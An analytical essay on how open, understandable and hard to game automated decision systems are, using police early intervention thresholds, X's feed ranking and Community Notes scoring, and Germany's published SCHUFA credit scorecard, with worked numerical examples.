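# Transparency, interpretability and resistance to gaming in automated decision systems

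## Three properties of a decision rule: open to inspection, understandable, hard to game

A decision system is a written rule, a points table or a trained statistical model that an institution uses to sort or score people, whether or not an official approves each result. Banks use them to choose borrowers, tax offices to pick returns for audit, and welfare agencies to decide whom to pay and whom to investigate. People who lose out often want to know how the system works, and institutions often reply that telling them would help cheats. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) traces this argument through policing, tax auditing, credit scoring and insurance.

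A decision system is transparent if the public, or some named group, can inspect its rule, code or data. It is interpretable if a person can understand how the rule turns inputs into a result and predict what a change in the inputs would do. It is resistant to gaming if it stays accurate when people respond to it in their own interest.

Many American police departments use a rule that anyone can read and that officers can easily get around. Early intervention systems flag officers who may be heading for an incident such as an unjustified use of force, so that a supervisor can step in beforehand. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Early Intervention System* order, an officer gets one point for each use of force, civil suit, vehicle pursuit, on-duty accident or complaint, except complaints that investigators judge unfounded. Three documented uses of force within three months trigger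 an alert, as do five points of any kind within six months or six within a year. The department's *Early Intervention System 4th Quarter 2025 Report* lists 152 alerts for 105 officers, and 52 of those alerts came from the use-of-force threshold.

An officer can do this sum in her head and time her uses of force to avoid an alert. Suppose she used force on 1 January and again on 10 March. A third use in March raises an alert. But the windows roll forward day by day, so by early April the January incident no longer counts, and a new use of force brings her count only to two. She has avoided the alert by waiting about three weeks, without changing anything else. Because of the longer windows, she cannot use force more than five times in any twelve months without an alert, even with perfect timing. Leaving an incident out of the records could also prevent an alert, since the department counts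 only documented force.

Several police departments told DSSG (Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme that has built early intervention systems) that their rules were very easy to understand and therefore easy to game. DSSG gave the example of an officer who has used force twice in 80 days and takes care for ten more, until the window has passed. It gave no count of officers who do this, so the complaint is evidence of what managers fear. The temptation must also depend on the consequences of an alert. San Francisco bars the use of its system for discipline or promotion, and the quarterly report shows no formal interventions, active or closed, although supervisors can start their own improvement plans, which the unit does not track. Officers have more reason to stay below the alert threshold in Minneapolis. Under the police department's *Early Intervention System* policy, managers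 weigh an officer's record when they decide on promotions, and three action plans or top-level alerts for similar behaviour within a year send the officer to Internal Affairs.

### Where the properties come apart

Seattle was more open than San Francisco. The Seattle Police Department's *Early Intervention System* (2020) sets separate thresholds for each branch of the force and lets employees log in to see how close they are to each one. A patrol officer, for example, reaches one threshold with more than six of the least serious uses of force in six months. This openness makes it very easy for officers to time their conduct to stay below a threshold, but it also lets them spot a wrong entry and ask for a correction, which they couldn't do with a hidden score.

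A simple rule can still be secret. One police manual, *Personnel Early Intervention System*, flags officers who use force five times within 180 days and carries a notice that its contents are "confidential for internal department use only". This is an odd defence against gaming, because the notice keeps the rule from residents, who can't game it, but not from people inside the department, including the officers who could time their conduct to the threshold. The manual has in any case appeared among the papers for a public meeting.

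San Francisco's table also contains a rule that is public, easy to understand and hard to game. An officer who is a principal in a shooting goes on alert automatically, with no minimum number of incidents and no time window. Shootings are difficult to hide, so in practice officers can avoid this alert only by not shooting.

A rule can also be open to inspection but hard to understand, as learned models often are. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) describes a police model with 432 features, drawn from officers' past incidents, their training and the neighbourhoods they patrol. A department could publish the whole model, but an officer who read it all would probably still be unable to work out how one fewer complaint would change her score.

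Transparency comes in degrees. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, De Laat (2017) argued that anyone who calls for it has to specify what the institution should disclose (the data, how the model was built, how it is used in decisions) and to whom (an oversight body, the people affected, everybody).

### Secrecy, lack of skill, complexity

Burrell's *How the Machine Thinks* (2016) gives three reasons why outsiders cannot see into automated decision systems. A company or state may keep the system secret on purpose, the outsider may lack the technical training to read it, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people apply them. Disclosure addresses only deliberate secrecy, while outsiders who lack training can get help from an expert. But when a learned model is too complicated, even an expert with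 the full code may be unable to follow it.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several ways to understand how a model works. The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the result. A weaker standard is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. One can also understand the training procedure, for instance by proving that it always settles on a single solution. Lipton separates all of these from post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a particular result without showing how the model works, for example by pointing to similar past cases. Lipton calls understanding of the mechanism "transparency", but in the terms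 used above it is interpretability, and a model can have it without being open to inspection.

Lipton argued that a linear model with enough features, or a long enough list of rules, can be harder to follow than a small neural network, although engineers often assume that points tables and decision trees are readable and neural networks are not. Single weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. So a lender who publishes a long table of weights may tell applicants little about how changing something would affect the decision.

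Complex models can still appeal to institutions, though, because they can be harder to game. De Laat treated gaming and inherent opacity as separate objections to disclosure, since gaming is a harm it can cause and opacity limits its benefit. But the second objection weakens the first, because a model that nobody can understand is also of little use to someone trying to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg made this argument in terms of the effort that gaming requires. A person may find one feature that is easy to alter, but to change the output of a complex model she will probably need to make coordinated changes to many features, and the total effort is what matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* similarly concluded that, in policing, simple threshold rules are prone to gaming and a learned model could be more robust.

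Learned systems can also replace a fixed threshold with a ranking. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) describes a version in which the department ranks its officers by their risk of an adverse incident over the next twelve months and flags as many of the highest-risk officers as it has the capacity to help. Whether an officer is flagged then depends partly on her colleagues, so she has no set number to stay under and no simple way to tell where she stands.

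The published results for such models mostly concern accuracy. *Aequitas* (2018) reports that a project team's model caught 10–15% more high-risk officers than the department's existing system and cut the false positive rate by 40%. Those are large gains, but they don't show how officers would behave once they knew what the model measured. A model can also be hard for people to predict and still easy to fool. Lipton pointed to image classifiers that fail after changes to a picture that are too slight for a human to notice. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that searches body-camera footage for misconduct. It warns that supervisors may trust the software too much and that officers may learn how to avoid its flags, though the simplest way to do so is still to turn the camera off. Minneapolis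 provides for both fixed-threshold alerts and alerts from a predictive model.

### Gaming and improvement

Institutions can seldom observe the quality they care about, so they use measurable proxies for it. A lender that wants to know about future repayment, for example, looks at past payments. Cofone and Strandburg base their definition of gaming on this gap between proxy and quality. They consider a rule gameable only if a person can raise her chances of a good decision without changing her underlying qualifications for it. If she improves those qualifications, she deserves the better result.

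*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to count them. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the count could buy many that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

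The claim that a measure fails once people have a reason to game it is too strong as a general law. Every San Francisco officer has a reason to avoid the shooting alert, yet it remains a good record of shootings. Cofone and Strandburg held that gaming requires a loose tie between the proxy and the quality it stands for, and a practical way for people to alter the proxy. De Laat argued that disclosure has only good effects for public rankings of hotels and restaurants, since an owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms. Guests' ratings of the food measure the food itself, whereas a record of card payments only helps to predict whether someone will repay a loan. But de Laat conceded that owners can buy favourable reviews, which corrupts the data without improving the rooms.

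People can game a score that describes someone else. DSSG built models that predicted which high-school students would fail to graduate on time, and school staff asked DSSG not to show the model to teachers. If the model gave mathematics grades a lot of weight, a teacher who feared being judged by the number of high-risk students in her class could inflate those grades. The risk scores would fall, but the students would probably still not graduate on time.

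In the police department, gaming is harder to distinguish from improvement than the definition suggests. The officer who takes care for ten days does treat people better for ten days. DSSG called this short-term effect beneficial but held that over the long run it defeats the purpose of the system, which is to find officers who need help. If the same officer kept up her restraint for good, with the same threshold in mind, the department would have what it wanted. On the tenth day, nobody could tell from the count whether her restraint would last.

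### A lender with two features

An invented lender makes the trade-offs easier to see. It gives 2 points for each month of on-time payment and 10 points for each credit card, and it lends to anyone who reaches 50:

score = 2 × months + 10 × cards

An applicant with ten months of on-time payments and one card has 30 points. She can get the 20 more she needs by paying on time for another ten months or by taking out two new cards. Under this lender's rule, a card earns as many points as five months of on-time payments, and she can apply for one in an afternoon.

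The lender may have counted cards because, in its old records, people with several cards repaid more often, since other banks had already checked them. That link weakens once applicants collect cards for the points. Cofone and Strandburg's account of signals explains why the two features behave differently. A signal is informative when it is easy to produce for people who have the quality in question and hard for people who lack it. Ten months of payments take little extra effort for someone with a steady income but are out of reach for someone who cannot pay. Getting two more cards is about equally easy for both. Lipton described a real counterpart, in which a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing her spending.

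If the lender publishes the rule, the applicant can check her score, dispute a missing month and see that ten more payments will get her the loan. Outsiders can also see that the rule is flawed, because it gives 50 points to a person with five cards and no payment history. But such people now know where to apply. An applicant who opens cards to raise her score does not always do harm. If she would have repaid the loan anyway, her two new cards correct a mistake in the score, and Cofone and Strandburg counted that kind of strategic behaviour as a benefit to society.

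If the lender hides the rule, the card count stays informative for a while. But an honest applicant then doesn't know what would improve her score, and she may cancel her only card to save money and lose 10 points without knowing it. Secrecy is also unreliable because, as Hardt and colleagues warned, information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from results. Here, two friends with fifteen months of payments each could work out that a second card helps if one was refused with a single card (40 points) and the other accepted with two (50). Whether secrecy can still be worthwhile under such conditions is a question for the formal models.

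The lender could instead keep the rule public and stop counting cards, but it would then have to move the pass mark. With a pass mark of 40 based on payments alone, our applicant still needs ten more months, and the results change as follows.

| Applicant | Months | Cards | Original score (pass at 50) | Payments only (pass at 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 10 | 1 | 30, refused | 20, refused |
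| After ten more months | 20 | 1 | 50, accepted | 40, accepted |
| After two new cards | 10 | 3 | 50, accepted | 20, refused |
| No history, five cards | 0 | 5 | 50, accepted | 0, refused |
| Steady customer, two long-held cards | 15 | 2 | 50, accepted | 30, refused |

Applicants can no longer use cards to raise their scores, and anyone can understand the remaining rule. But the steady customer in the last row now has to wait five months for a loan she would have repaid, even though she got her cards in the ordinary way and they were accurate evidence about her. Payment history is also only a proxy, though a closer one. A borrower could take out the smallest loan on offer, have the bank pay the instalments automatically, and reach 40 points without ever having managed a sizeable debt.

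## Public code at X: the feed ranking and Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for two decision systems. One ranks the posts in each user's For You feed. The other, Community Notes, decides which user-written corrections appear under misleading posts. X also publishes the ratings that notes receive, so outsiders can recompute the scores that determine whether a note appears. They can't recompute how a post ranks in the feed, because X doesn't publish the trained model or its users' data.

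### A sum of predictions

When someone opens the feed, X gathers candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely this particular viewer is to like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a hand-set weight and adds up the results. With some of the weights from 2023, the sum looks like this:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report) + …

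Twitter released much of the code behind this formula on 31 March 2023. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces the full list of weights from the company's repository. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engages with. The list showed that Twitter weighted replies far above likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that users could improve their own feeds by marking posts they disliked, because negative feedback had a high weight. But the essay warned that platforms change such weights often, and a published table is useful only while the company keeps it up to date.

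The release left out most of what determines the probabilities. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the model took in several thousand features of the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), pointed out that the data, key parameters and feature sets were missing from the code. In CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, researcher Sol Messing wrote that Twitter had published the code for fitting its most important model but not the model itself.

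The 2023 code did contain some rules that anyone could read, including one showing that paying increased an author's reach. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The September 2025 update removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer runs. The checkmark is now one of the inputs to the ranking model, which may raise or lower a score in response, but the release doesn't show by how much. Although X had added about 65,000 lines of code, outsiders could learn less about paid reach than they could from the 2023 release.

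Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running system depends on something X did not publish. For instance, all 30 ranking weights are set to a default of 0.0, and the real values are stored elsewhere. X's language model Grok can label posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release doesn't define either label. The old code also refers to 36 parameters that are no longer defined anywhere in the repository, and a reader who didn't check which parts still run could report on rules that X abandoned years ago. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using the gaps as a list of things for vetted researchers to request under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

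### A ranker without written features

In 2026 X replaced this code with much shorter code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to 20 January and describes a ranker built on the transformer architecture of Grok-1, an earlier language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A transformer is a neural network that learns from sequences, in this case what a user has liked, replied to or shared. X's own description, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), states that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The ranker still calculates the final score as a weighted sum of predicted probabilities.

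At first X withheld the weights again. Documentation on Mintlify shows that the scoring code takes them by name from a module X left out of the release. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said nobody could use it to audit the system. In May X added a small trained model so that people could run the whole process on their own machines. In July, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matches it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released the working weights on 13 August, together with the code that filters posts.

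The new weights differ a good deal from those of 2023. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the new code, X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5, changed the weight on reports from −369 to −234, and left the weight on likes at 0.5. Two invented posts show how much these changes can matter. The scores below count only likes, replies and reports.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
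|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 20% | 1% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Insult to a politician | 5% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 0.11 |

With the old weights the insult ranks above the photograph, and with the new ones it ranks below. The published weights therefore show something important about what the company rewards. But the calculation starts from probabilities, and the published code does not explain why the model predicts that 4% of such viewers will reply to the insult. That prediction depends on the model's trained parameters, the numbers it learned from users' behaviour, and X has not released those of the live model. The small model from May, which has only two layers, is a stand-in for the live one.

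This is why the later code can be easier to read but less informative about why a post ranks high. In 2023 an engineer who wanted to favour some kind of author or post often had to write a rule, which an outsider might find. A learned ranker can acquire the same preference without anyone writing it down. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Musk need not order a bias towards the populist right, since the model only has to learn that anger keeps people on the platform. The comment gives no measurement of the live ranker, so it shows only that such a bias is possible, and the code can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

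If X published the trained parameters, researchers could learn from running the model, though not from reading the parameters. They could give it two posts that differ in one respect, such as the author's checkmark, and compare the scores. Bekavac and Mayer propose this test for the 2025 ranker. It would measure the effect of the checkmark, but the model would still not be interpretable in Lipton's strict sense, since nobody could step through its calculations by hand. Even this test may not be enough for Grok's labels, because the system stores one label per post, and a researcher who ran the language model again on the same post might get a different one.

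X also began testing a tool for individual users in August. Users with access can download the labels that limited the visibility of their posts over the past month, according to Social Media Today. They must have posted at least ten times in that month, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. The tool explains one person's case, which the code alone could not do. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, has suggested that users give the source code and their account data to a language model and ask it what affects their posts.

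### Can authors use the published weights?

Some of the ranking rules are clear enough for any author to act on. After adding up the predictions, the system lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's top post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, then 43.75%, then about 34%, down to a floor of 25%. Replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows lose a quarter of their score, but original posts from those accounts do not. These rules give authors who know them a reason to post less often and to make more of their posts original. X presumably wants this, so disclosing the rules does no harm.

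The reply weight is more troublesome, because an insult can draw as many replies as a good question. Authors can't set the predicted probability of a reply themselves, though. They have to change the model's prediction for each viewer, which is based on how people have behaved before. X also adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for an original post when its author and the viewer follow each other. Two strangers can easily agree to do this to get the bonus, but it multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so it adds little for people who never talk to each other.

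There is demand for this kind of advice. Engadget reported that users began posting long threads about the January code as soon as it appeared, and Bekavac and Mayer describe much of the commentary on the 2025 update as attempts to work out how to reach more people. It is harder to know whether any of these attempts succeeded, since what people post after a release could change for many other reasons.

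X still withholds some of the numbers that would be most useful to cheats. An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing* (2026), lists among the omissions several severity cut-offs, which the company replaced with the dummy value 9.99, and the prompts behind its content labels. A spammer who knew a cut-off could stay below it, as the police officers could with their alert thresholds. Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules would help coordinated groups evade them, but point out that outsiders can't tell from the release whether a particular omission has this justification.

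### Whether people understand a model they can see

Even the published weights were easy to misread. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that they multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes it has already received. After the August release, many people missed this distinction and repeated that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. For the insult in the table, a 1-in-2,000 chance of a report lowers the score about as much as a 23% chance of a like would raise it. X has since added a long comment to the code to explain this. Specialists have also made mistakes with the weights. CSMaP's analysis of the 2023 weights equated a reply with 27 reposts, but it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts.

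Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested people's understanding of visible models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments using a statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the apartment's features and the result. The model used either two features or eight. All versions worked effectively the same way, so differences in people's answers had to come from what they saw.

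Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, as it could with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who had seen the workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

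The small visible model was therefore more interpretable, but people who used it were worse at judging when to overrule it. The participants were members of the public doing a short task, so the result applies better to an official who glances at a score before signing off than to an auditor who spends months with the code. A warning that a case is unusual might help the official more than a full list of weights.

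### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes uses a much smaller model. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then looks for numbers that best reproduce all of these ratings at once. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the central formula:

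predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ stands for how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term i_u is higher for a lenient rater and lower for a strict one. The note term i_n measures how helpful the note is after the model has accounted for the other terms. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint factor, f_u and f_n, whose product raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The system calculates these factors from the ratings, based on which people tend to like the same notes, without any labels for who is on the left or the right.

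The basic rule is that X shows a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and they fall into two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a note 1, and everyone in the second rates it 0. The model can reproduce this exactly with a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint factor of 0.5:

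first camp: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1  
second camp: 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0

The note misses both thresholds, although half of the raters gave it high ratings. If a note instead averages 0.8 in both camps, viewpoint has no effect on its ratings, the note term is 0.6, and X shows the note.

The note term is harder to estimate when only the first camp has rated the note. If all of them rate it 1, the note term and the viewpoint factor must add up to 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how to divide it. X's fitting procedure penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so it attributes most of the 0.8 to viewpoint. The note term would come out at about 0.13, which is far too low, and another hundred ratings of 1 from the same camp would hardly change it.

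A group with a single viewpoint therefore can't get a note shown just by voting for it. It also needs good ratings from people who usually disagree with it, and the obvious way to get those is to write a note they find useful. This makes Community Notes unusually hard for one side to game, even though anyone can read the rule. Agreement across camps doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. A note that repeats a mistake common to both sides could be shown, and a correct note that either side dislikes could be left out.

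### Blocking a note is easier

The same requirement gives each side something close to a veto. For example, if we ignore differences between raters and viewpoints, a note with 20 ratings that average 0.625 has a note term of 0.425, which is the average minus the constant of 0.2. That is just enough for the note to appear. One more rating, of 0, lowers the average to 0.595 and the note term to 0.395, and the note disappears.

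*Needs More Ratings* (2026) used real data to test coordinated attacks on the current Community Notes system. It found that a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five such accounts working together could promote only 4.0% of those they tried to promote.

Truong and colleagues studied larger groups by running X's published code on simulated ratings, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They had some raters mark down any note those raters found helpful enough to publish. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. These raters didn't have to coordinate. X has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions, and it worked well when few raters did this. Above 12%, they shifted those decisions so far that the filter no longer flagged them as outliers.

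The 12% figure comes from simulations of the core formula. X now runs several scoring modules on top of one another, as *Needs More Ratings* points out, so the live system may break down at a different point. The simulated raters also followed the formula's own assumptions about how people rate, and real raters may not.

The algorithm also withholds helpful notes when nobody is trying to game it. In a small test where every rater rated every note, Truong and colleagues found that it withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it withheld more than 40% under every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. Other research they cite suggests that the same happens on the live system. X published 8.3% of all notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which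 time most people who would see the post had probably seen it. Many of the unpublished notes no doubt deserved to stay hidden, but one cited study looked at misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note and found that in 74% of cases users never saw the note.

Researchers could find these weaknesses because X publishes the algorithm and the ratings. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, but Truong and colleagues could not test either version because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its code or data. Outsiders can also use X's published material to test repairs. *Needs More Ratings* proposes an additional rule that publishes some waiting notes based on precedents. Under this rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%. A wider safety margin reduces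 this increase in promotion, but the system then publishes fewer notes, and more slowly. The notes added by the rule also got somewhat lower grades than those X already publishes.

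## Germany's credit score after the formula was published

Since 17 March 2026, anyone with a copy of their data from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has been able to calculate their new credit score by hand. SCHUFA's disclosure goes further than that of X, which publishes the weights of its feed ranking but not the model that produces the predictions they multiply.

SCHUFA is a private company that collects reports from banks, shops, phone companies and energy suppliers on how their customers pay. In return, it gives them an estimate of how reliably a new customer will pay. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, says SCHUFA has files on about 68 million people, which is nearly every adult in Germany. Someone with a low score can be refused a loan or a rented flat, or have to pay in advance when ordering online.

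SCHUFA kept its formula secret for years. In 2022 it named the factors that went into the score but withheld the calculation. Basic Thinking, a German technology site, reported that the official reason was to prevent manipulation. SCHUFA then put a simulator online that asked about seven of 17 possible factors and returned an example instead of the user's own score. The company is a good test of the usual argument for secrecy because it later published the calculation it had said it needed to hide.

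### Two rulings on automated credit decisions

The pressure to publish came partly from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people have special rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the court held that a credit bureau's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it decisively, even though the bureau only supplies the number. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, the person scored can then demand human review of the decision, give their side of the case and contest the result.

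The court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score before these rights apply. The federation vzbv complained in an earlier statement, *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern* (2024), that consumers therefore can't tell whether they have these rights.

The second case, C-203/22, began with a phone contract in Austria for €10 a month. The operator refused a customer because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau, had given the customer a poor automated credit assessment. The bureau would not properly explain how it had reached that assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. It could, for example, tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Merely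 handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible enough explanation, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The court therefore asked for an explanation of the particular decision, which is different from transparency. A bureau could explain a decision without publishing its whole model, and publishing a complicated model in full might not explain the decision.

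Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain just by citing its trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal them has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not make it a general rule that trade secrets override the customer's right.

SCHUFA describes its openness as voluntary, but Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, notes that commentators thought the rulings had made it practically unavoidable. The Austrian ruling can't have been the main cause, because companies could test the new score just two months later, in April 2025, and SCHUFA must have designed it before then. The 2023 ruling and a draft German law on scoring came early enough to have contributed. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch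 in der Score-Welt*, lists the EU court, the draft law and long-standing criticism of the score as a black box among the reasons for SCHUFA's change of course. SCHUFA also points to changes in consumer behaviour since it built its previous scores in 2016, such as the spread of very small loans and price-comparison sites.

### Twelve criteria and 999 points

The old system used about 250 data points and produced separate scores for six industries. Consumers who asked for their score got another number, which lenders did not use. The new system gives each consumer a single score from 100 to 999, and companies see the same number. The score is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. An "inquiry" in the table is a credit check that a company requests from SCHUFA.

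| Criterion | Points | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None 264; just settled 100; settled a year ago 135; two years ago 152 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | Under 7 months 0; then 6; ten years 63; 15 years 75; 20 years 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Under 6 months 0; one year 23; five years 59; 15 years 81; no card 24 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Under 3 months 0; one year 12; ten years 49; 20 years 69; no contract 18 |
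| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None 117; one 82; two 44; three or more 0 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one 99; two 71; three 40; four or more 0 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None 66; three or more 0 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or up to three years 61; over six years 0 |
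| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | Under a year 0; over two years, or none 36 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | Instalment loan open or badly ended 0; none 9; repaid 19 |
| Property loan | 0–55 | Has one, or guarantees one 55; otherwise 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Bank has reported one 38; otherwise 0 |

The three rows on new instalment loans, remaining terms and revolving credit follow Jäger, who took them from SCHUFA's website two days after the launch. The other rows follow SCHUFA's own pages on each criterion. Some published lists are wrong, such as the one in Huertas, which includes the consumer's age and the number of phone contracts and starts the scale at 0. SCHUFA told Jäger that it does not use age, sex, name or origin. The twelve maximum values above also support this list, because they add up to exactly 999 and leave no room for a thirteenth criterion.

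SCHUFA's published formula is a scorecard in the strict sense, and it passes Lipton's test of simulatability because a person can do the whole calculation in a few minutes. One small gap is that SCHUFA says an inquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but its page on payment defaults doesn't give the number of points.

None of the twelve criteria measures income, savings or the amount a person owes. Someone with a €50,000 loan gets the same points as someone with a €5,000 loan of the same age and length. Banks often check income and spending themselves, but an online shop may not, and each company decides what score it will accept. A consumer can therefore calculate her score exactly and still not know whether she'll get a contract.

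### A default compared with a house move

Take an invented tenant who has lived in the same flat for 20 years. She has never defaulted and has no loans. Her oldest bank contract is over 20 years old, her credit card is ten years old, a bank has checked her identity, and one online shop has asked about her in the past year. In the order of the table, her score is:

264 + 94 + 74 + 69 + 117 + 99 + 66 + 61 + 36 + 9 + 0 + 38 = 927

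If she forgets a bill, ignores the reminders and pays only after the company has reported her to SCHUFA, her points for payment defaults fall from 264 to 100. This lowers her total score to 763.

Suppose instead that she pays every bill on time but moves to another city and applies for three credit cards over the following six months, each more than 28 days after the last. She loses 94 points for the new address and 117 for the inquiries, a total of 211, which brings her score down to 716. Expatica, a guide for foreign residents, gives the top class as 776 and above and the next, "good", as 709 to 775. She would drop one class in either case, but her score is 47 points lower here than in the case where she defaulted, even though she has paid everything on time.

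The default still lowers the score more than either the move or the inquiries alone, and while the bill remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies about the default. The comparison also assumes the largest possible loss from a move. Someone who had lived in her flat for only a few months would lose almost no points by leaving.

The losses also last for different lengths of time. The tenant who defaulted is still down 129 points one year after settling the default and 112 points after two years. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years, which restores her score. The tenant who moved regains the 117 points she lost to inquiries after twelve months, when they stop counting. But on SCHUFA's scale for addresses, she has only 63 of her former 94 points after ten years in the new flat. That leaves her 31 points short seven years after the other tenant has fully recovered,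 and she needs another ten years to regain them.

SCHUFA's 2025 position paper, *BDSG-Novelle unter den Maßgaben des Koalitionsvertrages umsetzen*, supports treating a default as a serious warning. It reports that people who had settled a default in the previous three years were ten times as likely to fail to pay as people without one. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that 164 is the right number of points. SCHUFA also says that people who have moved recently run into payment difficulties more often, but it doesn't say how much more often.

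### Which criteria people can change

Payment defaults account for about a quarter of all points, and the easiest way to score well on them is usually to pay one's bills, which is what the score is supposed to predict. A company can report an unpaid bill only after two written reminders, and at least four weeks after the first, so a customer who pays late but before the report keeps all 264 points. Because companies can report only undisputed bills, a debtor could game the score by disputing a valid bill to keep it off her record for a time, though she would risk being sued for payment.

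Three criteria that measure only time (the ages of the address, the oldest card and the oldest bank contract) are together worth 244 points. An applicant can't make an account older, so she has no quick way to game these criteria. Under the invented lender's rule from the first section, she could raise her score by taking out two new credit cards, but under SCHUFA's scorecard a new card initially lowers it. According to SCHUFA, an applicant without a credit card gets 24 points and one with a brand-new first card gets 0. The application also takes off 35 points if she has had no other inquiry in the past year, so her first card lowers her score by 59 points. After a year she is still one point worse off than if she had never applied, and only after five years does she come out 35 points ahead.

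A person can still collect these points by taking out a free credit card at 18 and never using it, which would give them 81 points at 33. SCHUFA reasons that an old card proves long experience of meeting financial obligations, but the published steps count only the card's age, not its use. An applicant would have to plan many years ahead, though, and a bank would first have to issue the card.

The address criterion may be easier to game. SCHUFA gets addresses from the companies that report to it, so a student who moves out but keeps her parents' address on her bank account might continue to earn points for that address.

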